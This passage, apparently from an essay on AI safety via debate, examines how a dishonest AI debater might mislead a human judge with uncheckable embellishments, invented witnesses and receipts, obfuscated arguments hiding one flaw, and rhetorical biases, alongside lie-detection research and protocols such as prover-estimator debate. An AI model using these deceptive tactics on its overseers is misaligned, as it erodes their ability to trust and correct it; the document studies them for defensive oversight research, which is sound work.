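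Holland and colleagues also propose a defence that lets the opponent challenge the average error over a series of recent steps. This exposes a small bias that always points the same way. A series of 256 steps is enough to catch the largest bias a debater could previously use safely, and a debater who used that bias would win less than 1% of the time. A bias half that size requires a series four times as long, which takes the judge more work to check.

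The result does not show that a liar can win with true details. Each biased report is slightly false but accurate enough to pass, and the debater who makes these reports is arguing for the right answer. Holland and colleagues measure how much the judge could learn about a hidden fact, which may be true, not whether the judge comes to believe something false. They mention framing and the order of evidence as ways to influence a judge, but their model includes neither.

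## Handling details that nobody in the debate can check

A dishonest debater can embellish safely by adding only details that nobody can test. In the earlier model, the opponent's chance *q* of refuting such a detail is zero, so adding it is worthwhile however small the gain *g*. The liar could say that the neighbour stopped on the doorstep, looked over his shoulder and muttered something before he took the parcel. If no camera covered the doorstep and nobody else was there, the honest debater can deny this but can't disprove it, however much time and money the judge allows.

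### The liar's dilemma

Psychologists have studied how liars deal with the same choice. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes a dilemma in which liars want to give many details, because a detailed account sounds sincere, but worry that an investigator will check them. They can resolve this by giving plenty of details that nobody can check. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who lit a last cigarette in a park and dropped it on the wet grass when a rabbit ran past. These details are vivid, but an investigator has nobody to ask about them.

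The verifiability approach, which the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed, looks for signs of this strategy. Coders go through a statement and count the details that an investigator could check, at least in principle. A detail counts as checkable if it concerns something that:

- the speaker did with a named or identifiable person
- such a person witnessed
- a security camera or photograph may have recorded
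- left a trace, such as a phone call, a card payment or a receipt.

Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, contrast a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. Other details fall between these two in how easy they are to check. Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, note that "a friend" is harder to trace than a named friend, though the police can always ask who the friend was. They also argue that an investigator can check a sight or sound only if the speaker says when and where it occurred.

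*Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) reports the first study of the approach. In it, 38 people wrote about what they had done in a recent half-hour, and some told the truth while others lied. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers and just as many uncheckable ones. Counting only checkable details correctly classified 79% of the participants, compared with 63% for counting all details, a difference of six people in this small sample.

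*The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) later combined 20 comparisons of liars and truth tellers, covering 1,532 people, from what Vrij and colleagues count as 14 studies. Liars again gave fewer checkable details, and the two groups' averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart (*g* = 0.42, where *g* is a standard measure of effect size, unrelated to the gain in the model). If the counts in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller will give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

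There is little good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details than truth tellers, as some researchers expected. Palena and colleagues found no reliable difference. A second meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), was inconclusive, because its data were about as likely if a difference exists as if it doesn't. Truth tellers also mention many things that nobody can check, since most of what people see and do leaves no record. The sign of a lie is therefore a lack of checkable details, and Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) describe even this as only indirect evidence in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*. A judge who hears about the muttering on the doorstep can't conclude from this one detail that the debater is lying.

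### Telling people that someone may check

The difference between liars and truth tellers grows when interviewers ask for details they can check. Vrij and colleagues report an effect of *g* = 0.80 in studies that did this, which would put a random truth teller ahead of a random liar about 71% of the time. Truth tellers can try to remember who saw them or how they paid. Liars would have to invent a witness or a receipt that the interviewer might then look for.

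*The verifiability approach* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher) describes an experiment with 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. The researchers warned half of them in advance that someone would assess whether their statements were checkable. Among those warned, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 checkable details and liars gave 7.0. *Extending the verifiability approach framework* (Harvey, Vrij and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment in which people were interviewed twice. Only the truth tellers added checkable details to their original statements. The liars seem to have preferred to keep their stories the same.

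*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) shows where liars put their extra effort. The researchers asked 410 people in Italy to write an email to their doctor requesting a sick note for COVID-19. Half had had the disease and described their own illness, while the other half made one up. About half of each group first read a warning that someone might verify the details. The table gives the average number of details per email. The uncheckable details are the total minus the checkable ones.

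| Group | Checkable details | Uncheckable details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no warning | 4.7 | 14.4 |
| Honest, warned | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Feigning, no warning | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Feigning, warned | 2.3 | 12.6 |

The warning more than doubled the number of checkable details that honest people gave and left their uncheckable ones unchanged. People who were feigning gave almost twice as many uncheckable details and no more checkable ones. Just announcing a preference for checkable evidence in a debate might therefore lead the liar to add more embellishment that nobody can check. The paper says that the warning raised the proportion of checkable details among feigners, but by its own averages the proportion fell from 28% to 18%.

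The honest emails in this study described a single illness with test dates, prescriptions and appointments. Ribatti and colleagues note that earlier studies of feigned illness, mostly of pain or psychological symptoms, did not find that checkable details revealed who was honest. In one of those studies, feigners responded to the warning by inventing checkable details, and they wrote longer statements than the truth tellers.

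### Doubts about the research on human liars

Most of this evidence comes from the people who devised the approach. Verschuere and colleagues cite a review that found 13 published reports on it, all co-authored by Nahari, Vrij or Fisher. They therefore ran an independent, preregistered replication of the mock-crime experiment with 72 participants. Liars stole and copied an exam paper, truth tellers went about their business on campus, and both groups received the warning. Truth tellers again gave more checkable details than liars, but the effect was less than half the original size (0.49 standard deviations, compared with 1.14).

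The total number of details separated the two groups better, at 0.80 standard deviations, as it had in the original experiment. Sorting details into checkable and uncheckable ones may therefore add little when the liars are people. Vrij, Fisher and Leal object that a liar who knows an interviewer is counting details can give more. This objection is stronger for AI debaters, since the chatbots in the persuasion experiments could produce dozens of claims in one conversation.

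Brennen and Magnussen add that most of the studies were too small and that nobody had shown the approach to work in real investigations. A judge can also learn little about one person from the difference between two groups' averages. With an effect of 0.42 and the same bell curves as before, a judge who distrusted everyone below the midpoint between the liars' and truth tellers' averages would wrongly distrust 42% of truth tellers. With an effect of 0.80, the judge would still wrongly distrust 34%.

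A judge may also have to expect different numbers of checkable sources from different speakers. In *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, liars named an average of 2.7 checkable sources and truth tellers named 6.1. But South Asian participants averaged 4.1 in their first language and 5.3 in their second, so a judge who ignored language could wrongly take a lower count as a sign of lying.

Two further problems matter more for debate. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* reports a smaller effect in studies that gave people an incentive to appear credible, and a debater always has that incentive. Human liars also seem to hold back checkable lies because they fear somebody will check, even in experiments where nobody does. Ribatti and colleagues verified none of the details in the emails, and say this is normal in research on the approach. An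 AI debater that learns from the results of many debates has no reason to hold back unless false details have made it lose. If judges reward details that merely look checkable, it will learn to invent named witnesses and receipt numbers.

### The unseen coin and the hidden story

The unrevealed coin flip that Irving and colleagues describe is the extreme case of an uncheckable claim. They mention it while discussing questions that depend on more material than a judge can examine, such as a huge image or the whole internet. Debaters can show the judge small pieces of this material, but debate works only if those pieces can't be fake. With the coin, the debaters have nothing to show and can only embellish. One may say that it rolled under a chair before landing heads, and the other that it bounced off a lamp and landed tails. Neither story is evidence of how the coin landed, so the judge should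 stay at 50% rather than reward the more vivid one.

Two experiments avoided this problem by giving the debaters a text that the judge could not read but could trust. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the questions were about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Pairs of people who had read the story, many of them competitive student debaters, argued for different answers. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story.

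The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right more often with debate. In consultancy, dishonest human advisers fooled them in 40% of cases.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, with AI debaters and both human and AI judges. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified if it matched and unverified if it did not. The judges' instructions were to trust only verified quotations. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly in the two experiments. Judges without help saw only the question and two possible answers.

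| Experiment | Debaters or advisers | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

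These AI systems date from 2023, so the figures are early results and a poor guide to what current models would do. GPT-4 made poor use of the text. It quoted about a third as much per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the debate. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. This supports the hope behind debate, though both sides in that setting could consult the same trusted record.

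Verifying quotations limits what a dishonest debater can invent, but it shows only that the words are in the story. A character may be lying or joking in the quoted passage. The opponent can respond by quoting the next few lines, because both debaters have the whole text.

That shared access also affects claims that neither side backs with a quotation. In the human experiment, debaters quoted slightly less per round than single advisers did, yet judges did better with debaters. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent fails to refute it, even without a quotation. That inference is reasonable when the opponent could have found a contradicting passage, but not for the neighbour's muttering, which the honest debater could not refute even if it never happened. The judge needs to ask what evidence the opponent could have produced before counting silence as agreement.

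### Three ways to treat an uncheckable detail

A judge can ignore an uncheckable detail, ask for something checkable that should follow from it, or count the lack of checkable support against the debater. Each policy makes embellishment less attractive, but each can also hurt an honest debater whose evidence is true but private.

Suppose the neighbour is innocent and the honest debater is defending him. At three o'clock the neighbour was across town at a support group that keeps no records and whose members never say who attends. The honest debater knows this but can't prove it. The dishonest debater says that a passer-by, whose name it doesn't know, saw the neighbour pick up the parcel. Based on the checkable evidence alone, the odds that he took it are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. All the figures in this example are invented.

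If the judge ignores uncheckable details, neither the passer-by nor the support group counts as evidence. The probability of guilt stays at 67%, and the honest debater loses despite having a perfect alibi. The policy removes the liar's reason to invent such details only if the judge fully ignores them, because even a slight effect on the verdict makes them worth adding. Striking these details from the transcript before the judge reads it would be safer than asking the judge to ignore them.

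Asking for a checkable consequence gives the honest debater a chance to recover. If the neighbour crossed town, he may have a bus ticket. Suppose a ticket for that journey is six times as likely to turn up if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Producing it would lower the probability of guilt from 67% (odds of 2 to 1) to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), and the honest debater would win. But if the neighbour walked and left his phone at home, the debater has nothing to offer and the probability stays at 67%. The debater could do worse by promising a ticket that the neighbour has since thrown away, because the judge may take the failed promise as a refutation.

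The consequence must also be less likely if the detail is false. An interviewer's guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that confirming that a person named by a suspect exists does not prove that the person was at the event. Likewise, proof that the support group exists would not show that the neighbour attended it. The guide also notes that people may not realise a camera or a phone network has tracked them. An honest debater may therefore need time, or a suggestion from the judge, to find evidence it doesn't know it has.

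The same request can expose the liar. The honest debater could ask which way the passer-by was walking, then check the answer against footage from the camera on the corner. In a police technique called strategic use of evidence, interviewers let a suspect give an account before revealing what they already know. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies in which liars contradicted the evidence much more than truth tellers did, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations. A debater with the footage should therefore ask a copy of the liar about the route before anyone mentions the camera.

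The harshest of these policies is to count a lack of proof against the debater. Suppose the judge thinks an alibi without proof is twice as likely to come from the defender of a guilty man as from the defender of an innocent one. An effect of 0.80 would justify about that ratio for someone below the halfway line. The odds of guilt then double to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, so the honest debater would have done better not to mention the support group.

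Missing proof is more suspicious when a true detail of that kind would usually leave a trace. Suppose the judge thinks the neighbour is 67% likely to be guilty, and that he was where he claims to have been if and only if he is innocent. If he claims to have been on a bus whose cameras record 80% of passengers, the absence of footage is five times as likely if he is guilty, which raises the odds of guilt from 2 to 1 to 10 to 1, or 91%. If he claims to have been at a support group where 90% of visits leave no trace, the absence of a record raises the probability of guilt only to 69%. A judge who applies the same penalty to both claims will be too lenient about the bus and too hard on the support group.

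A penalty for missing support also encourages liars to invent it, so somebody has to check at least a sample of the witnesses and receipts that debaters mention. The sample can be small if the punishment for inventing support is severe. With the figures used earlier, a false detail helps a liar only if the risk of losing the debate because of it is below 7.4%. If a liar loses whenever a receipt is found to be fake, checking one claimed receipt in 13 at random would be enough to deter them.

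Sometimes the judge should accept that nobody can settle the question. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the coin example, a debater could answer "nobody can show you how it landed", and an opponent who insisted on heads would have to produce evidence. They add that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to claim that nothing is certain, so a debater must defend a claim of ignorance like any other answer. The neighbour's defender could argue that the checkable evidence does not rule out his having been elsewhere, without asking the judge to believe in the support group. This works only if a debater can win by answering "undecided". In experiments that assign each side one of two answers, the argument can at best move the judge's probability closer to 50%.

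## Handling details that cost a great deal to refute

Even when someone could check a false detail, refuting it may cost more than the honest debater or the judge can afford.

### Three costs of refutation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a debate in which one AI system writes software and another reviews it. Suppose the first submits 5,000 lines of code and claims that they work, although one line is wrong. The reviewer could face three separate costs:

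- Finding the false detail: the reviewer may have to read thousands of correct lines to spot the wrong one.
- Proving it false: the reviewer may know which line is wrong, but the program might fail only after running for a month.
- Getting the judge to understand the proof: the reviewer may be able to show what the program does, but the judge may not know enough to see that this is a failure.

In the procedure for picking a challenge, the first difficulty lowers *c*, the challenger's certainty that a detail is false. The other two lower *s*, the chance of showing the judge in time that it is false.

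Debate is best at reducing the third cost. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing what it does. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up a version number. The rules can also reduce the reviewer's second cost by making the coder run any expensive test. But neither measure helps a reviewer who cannot find the wrong line.

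### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In an obfuscated argument, both sides know there is an error but neither can find it. This is an extreme case of the first difficulty. Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters in their team's physics debates could often defend a wrong answer this way. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question the team was studying.

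One of Barnes and Christiano's examples concerns a ball on a string attached to a pole. Suppose the ball is circling the pole, the string is winding round it, and the liar claims that the ball speeds up. The claim is false but sounds plausible, because spinning skaters speed up when they pull in their arms. An expert knows that, if we ignore gravity and friction, the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, so it can't change the ball's speed. But the expert can know this without knowing which step is wrong in a long argument about forces and momentum. One reader of their post noticed that the honest debater in their ball example had doubted every part of the argument equally.

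If a 100-step argument has one error and the challenger has no information about where it is, one challenge has a 1% chance of finding it, five have a 5% chance, and 90 have a 90% chance. Grouping the steps into ten parts of ten doesn't help, because the challenger has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right part and then a one-in-ten chance of picking the right step.

Added detail protects a dishonest debater when it hides an error. Ordinary embellishment adds false claims, so a longer story gives the opponent more to refute. But an obfuscated argument can grow longer while still containing only one error. If it has 1,000 steps, challenging one at random would find the error only 0.1% of the time.

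The prime-counting debate avoided this problem because the honest debater could count the primes in each half and see which count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano contrast this with a question about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A liar can claim that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is known to be very hard. They saw no such sign of difficulty in the physics arguments.

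The liar doesn't need to know where the error is either. Suppose the neighbour did not take the parcel, and nobody in the debate knows whether he was at home. The liar makes two claims:

- The neighbour was at home.
- If the neighbour was at home, he took the parcel.

If he was at home, the second claim is false. If he was out, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. So exactly one claim is false, and the liar does not know which. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each claim again, using another statement with an even chance of being true. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

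Checking a sample of steps does little to separate such arguments from honest ones. If the judge checks 20 of 100 steps at random, an argument with one error passes 80% of the time, and an argument with no errors always passes. A judge who initially thought both equally likely should be only 56% confident that an argument is sound after it passes.

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, an honest argument had reached about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement among the final claims was over whether something was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

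The honest debater may suspect that the liar's argument is flawed but be unable to explain why. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems might feel that an approach will turn out messy, but a judge without that experience cannot check the feeling. The evidence for this problem is informal, since the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden mistakes.

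Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only with arguments that are small enough for random challenges to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and its requirements include a protocol without obfuscated arguments. The 2023 method that lets a judge inspect only a few steps avoids the problem by making a debater write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for software, this would mean documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism of the code in advance.

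### Charging for a flaw without finding it

Another approach is to let the honest debater cast doubt on an argument without saying where it goes wrong. If an argument depends on 100 independent subclaims that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), so an opponent could agree that each one is probably true and still doubt the conclusion.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025, builds on this idea. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the defence is to be true. The corrected 2026 version works as follows:

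1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
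4. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A trusted random draw selects one combination according to those probabilities. The rule then gives a result of 1 if the claim would be true and 0 if it would be false.
6. If the prover said "too low", it scores the result minus the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. If it said "too high", it scores the reverse, and "about right" scores zero. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
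7. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and the probability the estimator gave it.
8. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

In the usual debate, the opponent chooses which claim to dispute and must find the error. Here the prover chooses the claim and must show that the estimator is wrong about something specific.

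Suppose a dishonest prover's argument needs all of its 100 steps to be true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%. The prover picks a step, says that 99% is too low, and a human checks it. In 99 cases out of 100, the step is true and the prover gains 0.01 points. In the other case it is false and the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is

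0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying "too high" would also gain nothing on average. The estimator has rejected the answer without finding the error, and the prover has gained nothing by hiding it.

The estimator has to give probabilities for whole combinations of steps, because the probabilities of the individual steps do not determine the chance that all of them are true. When each of 100 steps is 99% likely, that chance is 37% if the steps are independent, zero if exactly one is false, and 99% if they are either all true or all false. The protocol therefore does not multiply the separate estimates together, which would assume independence.

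This limits how many subclaims the prover can introduce at once. With 100 subclaims there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to list, so the prover would have to split the argument into a few parts at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do well enough using not much more computation than the prover. But their upper limit on the extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The two sides are therefore guaranteed to need comparable amounts of computation only when there are few subclaims per round.

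### Stability

Doubt that isn't tied to a particular step can defeat honest arguments too. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the honest prover knows it. A dishonest estimator can still give each step 99% and the conclusion 0% by claiming that exactly one step is false. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it is right but gains only 0.01 points, so the estimator can reject a correct answer with almost no penalty.

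Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates cannot greatly change the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those errors are combined,

P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

For an argument that needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then the doubt about each step is only 1% but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

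Now suppose 66 of the 99 published papers on a drug support its use, and the conclusion is that most of the papers do. At least 17 of the 66, or about one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Here ρ is about 4, so a 1% doubt about each paper creates at most about a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

Each round's rewards are ρ times the previous round's, so that an honest prover who eventually exposes a false estimate gains more than it lost earlier. With ρ set to 4 and one round of splitting, the opening reward is 1/16, or about 0.06 points. In the 100-step example, the dishonest estimator denies the honest prover this reward and loses only 0.01 points later, so it gains by lying. With a stable argument, the estimator would have to make a large error about at least one subclaim to reject the conclusion, and the prover could earn points from that error.

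Under this protocol, an honest debater does better to rely on independent pieces of support than on a chain of steps that must all be correct. For example, if any two of four witnesses would be enough to prove a case, the case can survive an error. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply a reliable set of tests that together make a strong case, even if no single test is conclusive.

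A dishonest prover cannot gain by making its argument unstable, since the honest estimator's guarantee does not depend on stability. But the protocol also rejects true answers when the prover can find only unstable arguments for them. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example because one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

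The original preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others, and this led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project, found and fixed the error. The corrected definition uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

### Checking a random part of the argument

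The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since devised a simpler protocol for stable arguments. It appears in Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, and needs no estimates from the second debater:

1. The proposer gives an answer, splits it into subclaims and says which are true. If these don't lead to the answer under the agreed rule, the proposer loses.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses.
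3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. The proposer splits that subclaim in turn. After an agreed number of rounds, a human judges whatever claim remains.

In the drug example, the challenger would pick one of the 66 supporting papers at random. If the proposer is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those papers are unsound, so one check has at least a 26% chance of finding an unsound paper. Eleven checks have about a 96% chance. If the proposer claimed that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the drug, a single error would overturn the majority and ρ would be 50. Because that exceeds the limit of 4, the proposer would lose even if all 50 papers were sound.

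The challenger does not have to know which subclaims are false, only how the argument fits together. This removes the cost of finding the false detail and replaces it with the cost of repeated checks. With *d* rounds of splitting, one run of the debate catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least

1/ρ*^d*.

For ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate has a one in 64 chance of catching the liar, so about 191 debates would give a 95% chance. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 final claims that three rounds produce if each claim splits into 99 subclaims.

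The protocol from Li and colleagues also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on how the prover behaves. The newer protocol rewards honesty on each question, and honest play is the best strategy for either side, whatever the other does.

These rules don't penalise a false detail that has no effect on the conclusion, such as the colour of the neighbour's coat, because the challenger's calculation gives it no chance of being picked. But the liar gains nothing by mentioning the coat, since the agreed rule doesn't use it and the human judges only the final claim.

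Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people for verdicts but can't examine how they reach them. Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and each step requires a separate human judgement. By their formula, a protocol that is right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound, needs at least 80 judgements. A judge without time for that many can't reliably tell an obfuscated argument of this kind from an honest one.

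A similar limit applies without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how a person could check the work of a single AI system. They find that spot checks are enough if a small share of wrong answers wouldn't change the result. If the result depends on every answer, the checker may have to examine them all. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They also doubt that developers can count on two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful.

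### Real models and human judges

All these results assume that a person can judge the final claim correctly, so they do not solve the problem of getting the judge to understand a proof. Occasional mistakes also matter when there are many checks. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, and one rejection is enough to lose, an honest proposer would get through 191 checks only about 15% of the time. Allowing a few rejections would help, but a liar caught in only one check in 64 (1.6%) would look much like an honest proposer wrongly rejected in 1% of checks.

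The honest side must also be able to break its answer into smaller claims that it can judge correctly. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. An AI system that has learned to recognise a pattern from millions of examples might be in the same position. The debaters and the judge also have to agree on how the subclaims determine the answer. This is easy when the rule is a majority of papers, but whether two witnesses are enough to convict the neighbour may be the main point in dispute.

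The proofs also don't show that training would produce debaters who play this well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists by giving a procedure for constructing one, but the procedure only works if the correct answers are already known. In practice, training would have to find the estimator some other way. They recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against a strong opponent.

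Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory has largely neglected learning. Earlier work usually assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in this paper's model they have to work it out from one verdict at a time. The paper describes problems that competing debaters never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters learn to solve after a limited number of mistakes.

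Wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage in this model, even when the debaters cooperate. For any number *d* greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, any learner can be made to commit a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* × *k*. When a system learns from supplied answers instead of debates, its error rate can eventually fall to about the error rate of those answers. The debate problems are worst cases built for a proof, so they do not show how much a few wrong verdicts would harm an actual AI debater.

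## Testing whether a debate format penalises embellishment

The proofs don't show how actual judges respond when a liar adds details and an opponent answers them. Experiments could settle this, but the closest one so far tested whether rhetorical techniques can sway people who judge AI debates, which is a slightly different question.

### Debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on four short detective stories with known solutions. Two AI debaters argued about each story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges were 369 people who had not read the stories. Each read one debate and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit, earning a $0.50 bonus if they were right.

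For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered version, one side kept returning to a fact from its opening, reasoned fallaciously, used jargon or argued at greater length. The altered side was truthful in half of these debates.

Across all four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used one, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Arguing at greater length (verbosity) had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points. But only about 75 people judged a verbose debate, and the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so the true effect could be zero.

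Verbosity is the technique most like embellishment. The side with the longer argument gave a second reason to suspect one person and a second to clear the other, each with supporting facts. In a story about a stolen necklace, for example, the facts used against the innocent Colonel Barrow included his visit to a restroom from which the necklace was visible and the large pockets of his baggy suit.

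The opponent had no chance to answer the added reasons, because the researchers rewrote only the longer side's speeches and kept the opponent's speeches from the ordinary debate. Any reply to the new material was a coincidence. An opponent who could respond to the added point about the pockets could have pointed out that the hostess put the colonel's coat in a closet when he arrived. The experiment therefore measures how much extra material helps when nobody answers it, as in the chatbot experiments where nobody argued the other side.

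The debaters also had to take every fact from the story, so an opponent could dispute what a fact meant but could never show that it was false. A dishonest debater who wins under this rule misleads with true details, whereas the argument from added detail is about false ones.

The way the researchers selected the debates may have inflated the results. Six AI models judged each altered debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it; otherwise, they generated a new version. In the 16 verbose debates that passed, 25 of the 96 AI verdicts (26%) had moved towards the longer side. This figure exaggerates how often a typical longer argument would sway an AI judge, because the researchers used the same verdicts to choose the debates. The measured effect on people may be inflated for the same reason.

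Judges of the debates did little better than guessing overall. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but they kept the same order in every version of a story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But judges were asked to identify that side after giving their verdict, so those who already disbelieved a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

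### Whether judges act on refutations

A refutation deters a liar only if the judge acts on it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) gives some evidence that human judges do. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and could respond to the other's turns from earlier rounds. Across five experiments with 507 people, judges chose the statement they thought was true before reading any arguments and again afterwards.

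Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who chose between statements and then read a debate about them. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the debate group started well below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have produced about nine of its 16 points of improvement. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of refutation, because an opponent both attacks the liar's claims and presents its own case, and the judges may have responded only to that case.

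Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably already knew many of the answers, so refutations could change little.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at how AI judges use criticism. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In a comparison condition, the first copy defended its solution without a critic.

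In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from chance.

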